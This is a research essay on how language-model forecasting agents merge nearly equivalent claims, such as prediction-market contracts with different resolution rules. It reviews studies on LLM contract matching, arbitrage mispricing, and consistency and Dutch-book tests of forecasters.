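In all three cases, the agent overlooked or undervalued the milder part of the claim, which was probably also the likelier part. Treating two claims as one means ignoring a few unusual days in the temperature contracts, but in these cases it meant ignoring most of the outcomes that would count as YES. An agent that has learned to look for rare exceptions could still make this error, because a modest strike or a routine inspection does not look like an exception.

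The Venezuelan case also fits the view that models treat what is usually true as always true. A strike on another country's soil is usually a major escalation, but a drone hitting an empty dock is an exception. Someone could test which explanation is right by asking the agent for the probability of the smallest strike that would count. A reasonable answer well above 15% would mean the agent had left that possibility out of its original forecast.

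### A rule that the agent did follow

The same Opus 4.6 agent can distinguish between two very similar claims. Liptay and colleagues print its full working on whether the union of Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days. Only strikes that began between 15 October and 31 December counted. The union had started a two-week strike on 13 October, two days too early to count, so a seven-day strike could take place in this period without one beginning in it.

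The agent wrote down the exclusion at the start. A few steps later it forgot the exclusion and concluded that the current strike had already settled the question as Yes. Two steps after that it caught the mistake, and its final answer begins by explaining why the current strike did not count. If it had answered before catching the mistake, its forecast would have been close to 100% instead of 72%.

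No new strike followed, so 72% was still a poor forecast, but for a different reason. The union's president had said that if the union took further action, it would be total. The agent recorded this condition during its research but left it out of its final reasoning, where it treated the threat almost as a plan.

This reasoning is evidence against any broad claim that agents ignore resolution criteria. The difference may arise because the exclusion was explicit in the Nigeria criteria, while phrases such as "at least one" and "any" leave the forecaster to think of the mild events that would qualify. That matches the yes/no tests, where models reliably stopped applying a rule once an exception appeared in the text. This explanation is a guess from four cases. A proper test would add a list of minor qualifying events to the criteria and check whether the forecasts rose.

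### News that changed what a word meant

Search results can also lead a model to answer a different question from the one asked. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They collected about 10,000 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025, filtered them down to 392, and used 150, with 25 in each of six subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news snippets added, which a search engine had returned for the question's text.

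One question was "Will MATS applications open in March?", and the correct answer was Yes. Without news, a model took MATS to be a recurring academic programme and gave a 58% chance. With news snippets, which were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show (also abbreviated MATS), the model gave 35%, reasoning that a show held in March would open registration months earlier. Karkar and Chopra call this "definition drift".

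The model flagged the problem both times. In the run with news, it wrote that "applications" might be the wrong word for a trade show, then raised its forecast from 30% to 35% in case the question was about a different MATS. If the right figures were 58% for the academic programme and 30% for the trucking show, a forecast of 35% implies only about an 18% chance that the question was about the programme. As in the sanctions case, the model mentioned the alternative but gave it little weight.

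This is only indirect evidence about near-equivalent claims, since a trucking show and an academic programme share only an abbreviation. The models also received no resolution criteria, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have ignored them. Karkar and Chopra do not name the model in this case or count how often this kind of drift occurred. Averaged over the six subjects, accuracy with news fell by 2 to 4 percentage points for three models and rose by about 3 for GPT-5. On 150 questions, 4 points is six answers. Karkar and Chopra attribute some of the harm to rumours and to too much focus on recent events.

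The paper's descriptions also need checking against its transcripts. According to the main text, in a case about tariffs on China, the news changed the model's answer from a correct No to a wrong Yes. In the transcript, the model answers No both times, although its probability of Yes rises from 12% to 42%.

In another transcript, a model separated two claims that collapse would merge. The question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be "above" 6,050 on a certain day. The model noted that this could mean at the close or at any time during the day, and gave 54% for the close and 60–65% for any time. The second number should be higher, because an index that closes above a level must also have been above it during the day, and nobody had prompted the model to compare the two.

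### How much the cases can prove

FutureSearch picked these cases from failures, as it did the sanctions and peso cases, so they don't show how often agents make this error. Picking from failures could also miss instances of the error, because narrowing a question lowers the forecast, and a low forecast scores well when the event doesn't happen. Almost 73% of BTF-2 questions resolved No, so many forecasts that narrowed the question would have scored well and been left out of the audit. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for forecasts that were right for the wrong reason.

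Weak evidence suggests that the error is not widespread. If agents routinely answered narrower questions than the ones asked, events would tend to happen more often than forecast. Liptay and colleagues instead describe the agents' calibration curves as having a "sag", like those of human forecasters, which usually means that events happened less often than forecast. Agents could still often narrow some kinds of question if other errors raise their forecasts elsewhere.

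The events may also have been unlikely. FutureSearch concedes that the Venezuelan strike was a surprise and that hindsight is a danger when sorting through failures. It would help to compare the agents' forecasts with the better forecaster's, as the paper does for its two political cases. The better forecaster gave the Nigerian strike a 30% chance and the agent gave it 72%. For the Brazilian bill, the better forecaster gave 70% and the agent 30%. The post gives no such figures for Venezuela, Iran or Lebanon, although FutureSearch has released the better forecaster's probability for every question in the dataset. As the post describes them, the three cases are good evidence that the agents' reasons suited a different question, but weaker evidence that a much higher forecast was justified at the time.

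All three forecasts also came from one model, and no one appears to have repeated the audit on models released since mid-2026. Between June and August 2026, FutureSearch tested newer models on a successor benchmark, BTF-3, which has 2,015 yes/no questions and 371 numeric ones. On the yes/no questions, Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.116, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.137 at its low effort setting. These scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones because the questions differ from those in BTF-2, and they are not broken down by why forecasts failed.

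FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* comes closer, because it checks whether the forecasts of nine agents on BTF-3, including one built on Opus 5, fit together. It gives the hypothetical example of an agent that puts the chance that Russia invades some European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance that it invades Austria at 7%. Substitution could produce numbers like these, in which a broad claim gets almost the same probability as a single dramatic instance of it. But the study adds up every kind of inconsistency, so it does not show whether Opus 5 narrows questions less often than Opus 4.6 did.

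## The view that treating near-equivalents as equal is usually sound

Most small differences between two claims don't affect the result of a forecast, but the cases so far come mostly from failed forecasts, where one did. Two contracts on the same election may name different news organisations as their source, set deadlines an hour apart and describe different procedures for disputes, and still pay the same amount. Anyone who makes a plan or places a bet ignores thousands of possibilities like these, because no person or AI could list them all or estimate the probability of each.

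People who hold this view think that treating near-equivalent claims as equal is usually a sensible way to save effort. They also think that language models already separate most of the claims that need separating, so the pairs the models merge are mostly ones that would never have diverged.

Whether to check for differences depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a trader holds 100 of the hedged pairs described earlier and would lose $96 if the contracts diverged in the unfavorable direction. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the expected loss is just under 10 cents, which is probably less than the time needed to read both sets of rules is worth. With 100,000 pairs, the expected loss is $96, so the rules are worth reading.

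Refusing to ignore any difference also makes comparisons harder. Nechepurenko treats contracts as equivalent only if they pay the same amount in every admissible situation. The study gathered data on more than 108,000 Polymarket contracts and 150,000 ordinary Kalshi markets, but it does not compare the two exchanges numerically, partly because it has not yet established which contracts match.

### Matching 100,000 events across ten platforms

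The best evidence for the defence comes from Gebele and Matthes, who used language models to find matching contracts among 102,275 events listed on ten platforms up to August 2025. They left out sports. Comparing every event with every other would have taken around ten billion comparisons, so they narrowed the field in steps:

1. Filtering. A language model assigned each event to one of twenty categories. The researchers kept only pairs in the same category that were on different platforms and open at overlapping times, which left roughly 10,000 candidates per market.
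2. Retrieval. An embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, turned each market's text into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers kept the 20 closest candidates for each market.
3. First check. A language model discarded candidates that were clearly neither equivalent to the market nor a subset of it.
4. Second check. A language model compared the YES-regions of the remaining pairs in more detail.
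5. Human validation. One annotator labelled 1,000 candidate pairs, most of them obviously unrelated, and another 1,000 from the harder final stage.

The process found 6,709 equivalence relations and 6,421 subset relations, involving about 6% of all events. On the harder sample, agreement was 0.94 on the kappa scale, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree. Gebele and Matthes estimate that the false-positive rate is below 2%.

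They also compared the matched markets' rules and, where available, their outcomes. Among the pairs labelled equivalent, they found only one exception, the New York temperature contracts, which settle on different weather stations. One exception among thousands of relations strongly supports the defence. If 1% of the 6,709 had visibly diverged, they would have found about 67 exceptions. But the check could only detect divergences that had already happened, and the paper does not report how many pairs had outcomes to compare.

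The human annotator and the pipeline both missed the difference between the weather stations. Shared errors like this count as agreement, which limits what the agreement figures can prove.

### The benefit-of-the-doubt rule

The pipeline's instructions required the model to merge some claims that differ. The prompt for the first check uses the strict definition of equivalence, under which every possible outcome counts. The prompt for the second check covers only "all realistic scenarios" and instructs the model to ignore "contrived edge cases".

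That prompt also contains a "benefit of the doubt rule", under which the model should assume standard conventions where a contract leaves out details. If one contract names a widely accepted data source and the other names none, the model should treat the contracts as equivalent unless the source would realistically change the result. A model that follows these instructions will merge some pairs whose differences it has noticed, so a wrong match isn't evidence that it overlooked a difference. The paper doesn't name the language model, so it is hard to say which systems the results apply to.

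Such a rule helps a model read a question as it was meant. *Semantic Trading* (Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu, 2025) quotes a Kalshi contract that resolves to Yes if the US president "has been impeached before Jan 20, 2029". Read literally, that condition was met before trading began, since the House impeached Donald Trump in 2019 and 2021. A sensible reader assumes that the contract means a new impeachment, and a model that didn't would get it wrong.

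The prompt's instructions conflict for the temperature contracts. The model is supposed to ignore "alternate but standard data sources", which describes the two weather stations well. But it is also supposed to reject a match if there is a "concrete, plausible situation" in which the contracts would resolve differently, and a two-degree gap between the stations is such a situation.

The output format is a more basic problem. The model had to answer 1 or 0 and give a reason of two to five words, so it had no way to record that two contracts agree on, say, 97% of days. Even with an excellent estimate of how often they diverge, it would have had to either treat them as equivalent or reject the match. A trader using the list would see that two contracts match, but not how often they diverge.

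The researchers themselves treat a relation that almost always holds as certain. In the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory settled according to news networks' calls, and Kalshi's settled according to who was inaugurated. Gebele and Matthes treat the Kalshi contract as a strict subset of Polymarket's, so that YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi together always pay at least a dollar, and they call the return "deterministic". They concede in a footnote that a candidate the networks declare the loser could still take office, in which case both halves of the bet would lose.

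They were probably right to set this possibility aside, because it was so remote. But the price gap before election night averaged only about three cents, so a 3% chance of that outcome would have cancelled the expected profit.

### Whether models separate the claims that matter

*Semantic Trading* tests the defence's empirical claim more directly and has two quite different versions. In the first, from December 2025, Capponi and colleagues gave a language model groups of Polymarket contracts that resolved between April and July 2025. The model proposed pairs whose outcomes were "very likely to be related" and predicted whether each pair would resolve the same way or opposite ways.

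That version did test trades. After the first contract in a pair resolved, a simulated trader bought the side of the second contract that the model's prediction implied. The table shows averages over 30 trials per month.

| Contracts from | Predictions correct | Return on trades |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 62.0% | +24.8% |
| May 2025 | 60.7% | +8.7% |
| June 2025 | 72.6% | +47.5% |
| July 2025 | 50.9% | −12.3% |

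The figures combine pairs predicted to resolve the same way with pairs predicted to resolve differently, so there is no separate result for supposed near-equivalents. Returns also varied widely between trials, with standard deviations of 26 to 42 percentage points.

The accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing how often contracts resolved No. If four in five did, two unrelated contracts would resolve the same way 68% of the time. Many of the proposed pairs were also much less closely related than near-equivalents. For example, the model predicted that a contract on a US tariff on European alcohol would resolve the same way as one on European tariffs against the US, because one would probably provoke the other.

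The model made a clear error in another example, where it paired "Will Trump increase tariffs on Canada before May?" with "Will Trump remove tariff on Canada before May?" and predicted opposite outcomes with 95% confidence. Its explanation was that if one answer was Yes, the other had to be No. But both answers are No if Trump leaves the tariffs alone, so the model had treated "at most one of these is true" as "exactly one of these is true". If the contract on an increase resolved No, the trading rule would call for buying YES on removal. Capponi and colleagues present the pair as a near-textbook case of opposite outcomes, so they seem to have missed the difference too.

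The current version, from October 2026, uses Kalshi contracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, proposed links between contracts and gave each link a direction and a strength. The researchers then measured whether the prices of linked contracts moved in the predicted directions, and compared the linked pairs with matched control pairs.

With prices sampled every three hours over the rest of each month, the correlation for linked pairs was 0.071 higher than for the controls. The difference was 0.107 for links the model rated medium or high strength and 0.213 for those it rated high, so the ratings seem to carry some information.

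These effects are still small. The average correlation was only 0.045 for linked pairs and −0.026 for the controls, whereas two actively traded near-equivalents should move almost together. In absolute value, the correlations were barely higher for linked pairs than for the controls (0.193 against 0.185). The researchers also tried 1,344 combinations of settings, and no result covering all eight months remained significant at the 5% level after they corrected for the number of tests.

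The paper's example about the presidency is better support for the defence. It keeps four Kalshi contracts apart:

- The president is impeached.
- The president is impeached and the Senate convicts him.
- Trump resigns.
- Trump leaves office early for any reason.

Conviction requires impeachment and ends a presidency, so if the second contract resolves yes, the first and fourth must too. Resignation also implies the fourth. But impeachment and early departure can each happen without the other. Trump, for example, was impeached twice in his first term and served to the end.

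An agent that merged these claims could make a costly mistake, so listing them separately is useful. But they are easy to tell apart because their titles use different words. The temperature contracts have almost identical titles but different rules, and this study excluded local weather contracts.

### How often linked contracts are mispriced

An agent that treats two claims as equal will bet on them only if their prices differ, so the harm depends partly on how often prices differ. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for inconsistent prices in Polymarket contracts that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. In 7,051 of 17,218 contracts, the YES and NO prices added up to noticeably less than a dollar at some point. In 662 of 1,578 markets with several possible outcomes, the outcomes' prices did not add up to a dollar. They estimate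 that traders made about $40 million from these gaps.

These figures probably overstate the mispricing. Saguillo and colleagues used completed trades and carried old prices forward for up to two and a half hours, so some of their gaps may compare prices from different moments. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) rebuilt Polymarket's lists of open orders from 308 million messages sent over one week in May 2026. The YES and NO sides mirrored each other exactly except for 20 isolated glitches in the data feed. Gebele and colleagues also estimated arbitrage profits for the same twelve months at $291,424, using stricter criteria that exclude gaps between YES and NO on a single contract.

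Both estimates also concern claims whose relationship always holds. YES and NO on one contract cannot both lose, so a trader who relies on that is not treating near-equivalent claims as equal.

Saguillo and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a small open model from early 2025, to look for links between separate contracts, and it did badly. They gave it 46,360 pairs of contracts about the 2024 US elections and got usable answers for 41,633. An automated filter left 374 pairs that seemed linked tightly enough to guarantee a profit. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 13. Some of the rejected pairs were only loosely connected, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency. In others, the model had confused the popular vote with the electoral college, or the Senate elections with the House elections.

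This is direct evidence of collapse, although newer models have long since surpassed the one tested. It also shows that a model with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the pairs it flags. The model wrongly flagged only 361 of roughly 41,600 unlinked pairs (0.9%), but these errors made up 97% of all the pairs it flagged because truly linked pairs were so rare.

Gebele and Matthes don't say whether their figure of "below 2%" is a share of all unmatched pairs or a share of the matches. If it is a share of unmatched pairs, more than 2% of their matches could be wrong. The high agreement on their harder sample suggests that the problem is far less severe than in the election pairs.

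Almost all of the election pairs that passed the manual check were mispriced at some point, but traders made only about $95,000 from them. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) gives a cleaner measurement from basketball. It compares contracts on whether a team would win a game with contracts on whether it would win by more than a set margin. Winning by the margin implies winning, so the margin contract should never cost more than the win contract. Across 173 games in February and March 2026, prices broke this rule about 0.18% of the time during play and almost never before it. The typical violation lasted 16 seconds.

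A trader who exploited one of these gaps would receive one dollar, or two if the team won by less than the margin. The two-dollar outcome never occurred in the 290 episodes, so a trader who had treated the contracts as equivalent would have lost nothing. That fits the defence well, but the test was easy to pass because the contracts could only diverge in the trader's favour. Many episodes also came from the same games, leaving at most 173 independent games. Even if the true rate of two-dollar outcomes were 1.7%, a sample of that size would contain none about one time in twenty.

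### Wrong matches among the largest price gaps

Traders look for matched pairs whose prices differ, and prices are more likely to differ when the contracts themselves differ. The pairs that look most profitable may therefore include a far higher share of wrong matches than the full list. The average error rate may then be too low for traders, though it would be right for an agent that bet on matched pairs at random.

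Suppose 2% of matches are wrong, and wrong matches are ten times as likely as correct ones to show a large price gap. These numbers are invented, as are the table's figures for the share of matches with large gaps.

| | Number of pairs | Share with a large gap | Pairs with a large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 980 | 5% | 49 |
| Wrong matches | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| All matches | 1,000 | 5.9% | 59 |

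Ten of the 59 pairs with large gaps, or about 17%, are wrong matches. That share depends heavily on the assumed ratio, meaning how many times as likely wrong matches are as correct ones to show a large gap. At a ratio of three, the share would be about 6%, and at twenty it would be about 29%. No study here measures the ratio. Gebele and Matthes could estimate the ratio by ranking their matches by price gap and having someone read the full rules of the top hundred.

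Two contracts about the US Federal Reserve chair in May 2026 show how a wrong match can produce a large price gap. Polymarket's was on whether Jerome Powell would depart as chair by 16 May, and Kalshi's was on whether the Senate would confirm a successor by 15 May. *When confirmation isn't departure* (speculamarkets, 2026), a post by a company that sells prediction-market data, reports that the two prices were 7.75 points apart on 12 May. The Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh in time, so Kalshi's contract resolved Yes. Powell stayed on temporarily, which did not count as departing under Polymarket's rules, so Polymarket's contract resolved No.

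Kalshi's price was probably higher than Polymarket's on 12 May, since confirmation could come before departure. If so, someone who saw the gap as a guaranteed profit would have bought YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi, and lost both stakes. Human traders were also slow to notice the rule. Polymarket's price was still 89% on the Friday evening, after only $51 of trading in 24 hours. It fell to about 7% within four hours as traders put in more money.

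Reading the rules would have prevented that mistake, but it does not always help. At the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced during the halftime show, and viewers could not tell whether she was singing. Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether she would perform. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Kalshi found the case ambiguous and settled at the last traded price, paying 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that Polymarket's final ruling was that she had performed. A trader holding YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket would have received 26 cents instead of a dollar. The "standard conventions" that the matching prompt relies on did not determine what counts as a performance.

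Many large price gaps are not caused by wrong matches. Gebele and Matthes found typical gaps of 2–4% even between the most actively traded matched contracts, after allowing for trading costs. They attribute these gaps mainly to the difficulty of arbitrage across exchanges, where a trader must leave money in both contracts until they settle. Their companion paper, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), gives the example of a bet that would return about 4.2% but tie up the money for most of a year. A hedged pair bought for 96 cents offers the same return. Few traders may want to tie up money that long for that return, so the gap can last even if the contracts are identical. The more large gaps this explains, the smaller the share that come from wrong matches.

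Fair prices would also reduce the losses, because a fairly priced wrong match breaks even on average. With ten-cent gaps and 17% of the pairs wrong, the trader's expected profit per pair falls from 10 cents to about 8. Betting too much is still the greater danger. If the ten-cent gaps are fair, at least 10% of the wrong matches, or about 1.7% of all the pairs bought, would lose the whole stake. A trader who staked everything each time would have roughly an even chance of ruin within forty bets.

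Gebele and Matthes ran a simulation that comes close to testing this. Starting in 2022, a simulated trader always bought the matched pair with the highest annualised return and held it until it settled. The trader made 15 trades in 800 days and gained about 1,219%. If it reinvested all its money each time, it gained roughly 19% per trade on average, which means it paid about 84 cents for pairs expected to return a dollar. Wrong matches should be most common among pairs with gaps that large. If 17% of such pairs were wrong, 15 random picks would all be correct matches only about 6% of the time.

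The trader's success is weaker evidence against a share as high as 17% than it appears, because wrong matches can still settle the same way, as most near-equivalents do. The paper also doesn't say whether the simulated payments came from the contracts' actual settlements or from the assumption that matched pairs always pay a dollar.

An agent can still avoid most of the reading if it treats matches as equal when it searches for pairs and reads the full rules only when it finds a large gap. In the invented example, it would read the rules for 59 pairs instead of 1,000, and those 59 would include half of the wrong matches. The other half show no large gap, so the agent would have little reason to bet on them.

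## Whether consistency tests can find the error

Near-equivalent claims rarely diverge, so it can take a long time to catch a forecaster treating two of them as one. Researchers can run consistency tests before any of the events happen, by asking the forecaster several logically related questions and checking whether the answers are coherent.

Consistency tests compare answers to similar questions. They find many errors, but a forecaster can pass all of them while treating two different claims as identical.

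### Writing the related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an automated test with four steps:

1. Base questions. They collected 242 usable questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used another 1,000 that language models had written from news articles. Each had a title, a body with the resolution criteria, and a date.
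2. Related questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote questions with a known logical relation to the base questions, such as a negation or a rewording. When a check combined separate base questions, a model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the top 200.
3. Verification. Another model call rejected sets of questions that did not have the intended relation.
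4. Forecasts. The forecaster answered each question in a separate query, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

The test has ten checks. The table gives four of them, with the share that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed.

| Check | Rule | Failed, site questions | Failed, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of P and "not P" add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
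| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same claim get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, then Q is at least as probable as P | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | The probability of P, times that of Q given P, equals that of both | 41% | 66% |

### Turning an inconsistency into a profit

A forecaster rarely gives exactly the same number twice, so the test must distinguish small variations from serious inconsistencies. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

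In this test, the forecasts serve as opening prices set by an automated market maker, a program that changes its price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from *p* to *r* earns ln(*r*/*p*) if the claim is true and ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it is false. Either amount can be negative. The trader chooses new prices to maximize total earnings across the claims in the worst case, and that worst-case total is the violation score.

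Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to a claim and 40% to a paraphrase of it. The trader's best choice is to move both prices to 0.555:

- If the claim is true, the trader loses 0.232 on the first wording and gains 0.327 on the second.
- If the claim is false, the trader gains 0.394 on the first wording and loses 0.299 on the second.

The total is about 0.095 either way. A set of forecasts fails the check if its score is at least 0.01, which is about the score for giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. By that standard, o1-mini failed more than half of the paraphrase checks.

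Among the models tested, those that scored worse on the conditional check tended to make less accurate forecasts. The correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on the site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The correlation was weaker for the paraphrase check, the closest of the ten to the problem of near-equivalent claims, at 0.57 on the site questions and 0.13 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may just be better at both consistency and forecasting.

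They also tried to make forecasts more consistent by replacing each one with the price the trader would have chosen. They applied this to GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for claims and their negations, repeating the correction four times. Failures on the negation check fell from 43% to 9%, but failures on the conditional check rose from 88% to 96%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. When they corrected forecasts for paraphrases instead, the Brier score improved slightly, to 0.175. Making forecasts consistent on one kind of question therefore does not guarantee that they will be consistent on others or accurate, which matters for using coherence as a training signal.

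### Dutch books against fifteen models

Each of the ten checks tests one rule. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead test whether a whole set of forecasts could fit together. They use Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

Their questions concern a stock's return on the next day. Each prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of one, without naming the company. The next day's return was divided into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. The models gave a probability for each event in a separate session. The sample covered two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025, or 100 cases.

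To measure incoherence, Andrews and Sarkar imagine a trader who can bet for or against every event at the model's stated probabilities, with stakes that add up to at most one unit. Each choice of stakes has a lowest profit across the four ranges. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the stakes that make this lowest profit as high as possible.

In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave a probability of 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to a return between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to a return between −1 and 1. The last number should be the sum of the other two, 78.33%. The trader bets one third of a unit on each narrow range and one third against the wide one. The bets on the narrow ranges cost 0.261, and the bet against the wide range brings in 0.272. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the trader keeps about 0.011.

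The guaranteed profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. A guaranteed profit of 0.011 means that any coherent set of probabilities differs from the model's answers by at least 1.1 percentage points on at least one event.

Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model released in August 2025. The average guaranteed profit from its answers was 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases, at least 0.005 in 15, and at least 0.01 in six. Rounding the answers to four decimal places could explain a profit of at most 0.00005.

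GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, which also included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all available by September 2026. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average profit, 0.199. Making its answers coherent would require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

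Incoherence grew when the questions linked several events. Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks at once, then added the 16 joint events in which each stock's return falls in a particular range. This raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic test. Adding questions can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets with equal numbers of questions. Sets with tighter logical links still produced higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. This matters for near-equivalent claims because "A but not B" is a joint event of the same kind.

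The prompt also affected incoherence, which rose sharply when the researchers added a news headline about the company. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," raised it too, in some cases about tenfold. Averaging five runs helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. These experiments tested only GPT-OSS-120B, and only on stock returns, so other models and subjects may behave differently.

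Because the method needs no outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008.

Earlier work found that incoherence can follow a regular pattern. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events. It combined their answers into sums that should equal zero, such as the probability of A, plus that of "B but not A", minus that of "A or B". The errors depended on how many more terms a sum added than it subtracted, as they do in people. This would happen if the models pulled every answer towards 50%, because each extra added term would add a similar error.

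### Coherent forecasts that miss the difference

Let A be "Central Park reaches the threshold" and B be "LaGuardia reaches the threshold". The table compares three invented sets of forecasts. The bottom row uses Andrews and Sarkar's measure of guaranteed profit.

| Claim | Realistic forecasts | Complete collapse | Partial collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| B | 55% | 53% | 53% |
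| A but not B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| B but not A | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Guaranteed profit | 0 | 0 | 0.0075 |

The forecaster in the "complete collapse" column is coherent. Its numbers would all be right if the two stations always agreed, which the laws of probability allow. Asking it more questions about A and B would not reveal the error either, as long as its answers followed the same assumption.

A trader could still exploit this forecaster by taking tickets on "A but not B" at its price of zero and collecting if A happens without B. But the tickets pay nothing on days when the stations agree, so the profit is not guaranteed. The bet is therefore not a Dutch book, and only outcomes can show that the price of zero was wrong.

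Partial collapse is easier to find. This forecaster gives sensible answers when asked about the differences between A and B, but gives A and B the same probability when asked about each separately. If "B but not A" is three points more likely than "A but not B", then B must be three points more likely than A. The trader can guarantee a profit of 0.0075 by betting a quarter of a unit on each of B and "A but not B", and a quarter against each of A and "B but not A". A test like this might catch an agent that mentions an exception and then disregards it, as in the sanctions case, but only if the test includes questions about the exception.

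Both papers acknowledge that coherent forecasts can still be bad. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but coherent. Collapse is harder to notice than either of these failures, because the forecasts for A and B can both be nearly right.

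The consequence check has the same weakness. One of Paleka and colleagues' examples pairs two claims about a meningococcal epidemic, one with a threshold of 15 infections per 100,000 people and the other with a threshold of 10. Any outbreak that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so the claim with the lower threshold must be at least as probable. A forecaster can pass this check by ignoring the thresholds and giving both claims the same probability.

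### Accurate forecasts that fail

A consistency check can also fail a forecaster who correctly distinguishes two nearly equivalent claims, if the person or model writing the check treats them as equivalent.

The realistic forecasts of 52% and 55% would pass if scored as answers to two paraphrases, because their violation is about 0.0009, well below the cut-off of 0.01. But the score is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. In the earlier invented example, a major US attack on a country had a 1% chance and any strike had a 5% chance. If a test treated those claims as paraphrases, the correct answers would score about 0.016 and fail, while a forecaster who gave 5% to both would score zero and pass.

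A careful test writer would probably not confuse those two claims, but Paleka and colleagues' materials contain smaller slips. One worked example in the prompt for verifying consequences treats it as valid to infer that a computer that can receive emails is connected to the internet. That is nearly always true, but a computer on a closed office network can receive emails from a local server. The example therefore contradicts the prompt's instruction to reject any implication that needs extra assumptions.

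A sample question taken from Metaculus contains another slip. Its processed title sets the deadline for SpaceX to land people on Mars as "before 2030", but its body counts any landing up to 31 December 2030. A landing during 2030 would therefore satisfy the body but not the title. If GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase using the title's deadline, the consistency test would penalize a forecaster who noticed the extra year and gave the two versions different probabilities.

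The paper does not report how many of its supposed paraphrases differed slightly in meaning. Some of o1-mini's failures could therefore be correct distinctions, although a failure rate above 50% is probably too high for this to explain most of them.

### Asking about the divergence directly

To test for collapse, a researcher has to ask the forecaster how likely the claims are to diverge and then check how often they do. The New York temperature contracts would suit this test because both stations publish a reading every day. The researcher would choose the dates and thresholds in advance, ask for the probabilities of "A but not B" and "B but not A", and compare the average probability with the observed rate for each direction separately.

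Averages alone cannot show whether a forecaster knows which pairs are risky. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster can look well calibrated on unlikely events by giving every question the base rate. Answering 3% for every pair, for example, might match the overall divergence rate. The researcher should therefore compare days when the forecast is close to the threshold with days when it is far from it, since a good forecaster would give higher probabilities on the close days.

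The sample also has to be large. If the divergence rate is 1% and the cases are independent, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no divergence. With 1,000 cases and a true rate of 2%, the observed rate would usually fall between about 1% and 3%. Several thresholds on the same day are not independent cases, because they depend on the same two readings.

Mistakes in recording outcomes could hide a rate this low. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites an error rate of 1–5% for an automated system that looks up how questions resolved. If such a system got 2% of answers wrong, with independent errors on A and B, two claims that never diverged would appear to diverge about 4% of the time. Using the official station readings would avoid most of this problem.

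Direct questions could also change the behaviour being tested. A forecaster asked for the probability of "A but not B" is in effect told that the claims can differ. It might answer 2% and still ignore the difference when comparing prices. The researcher should also ask for the probabilities of A and B in separate sessions, without mentioning the other claim, and check whether the gap between them matches the forecaster's answers to the direct questions. This check would not show whether the forecaster's bets match its stated probabilities.

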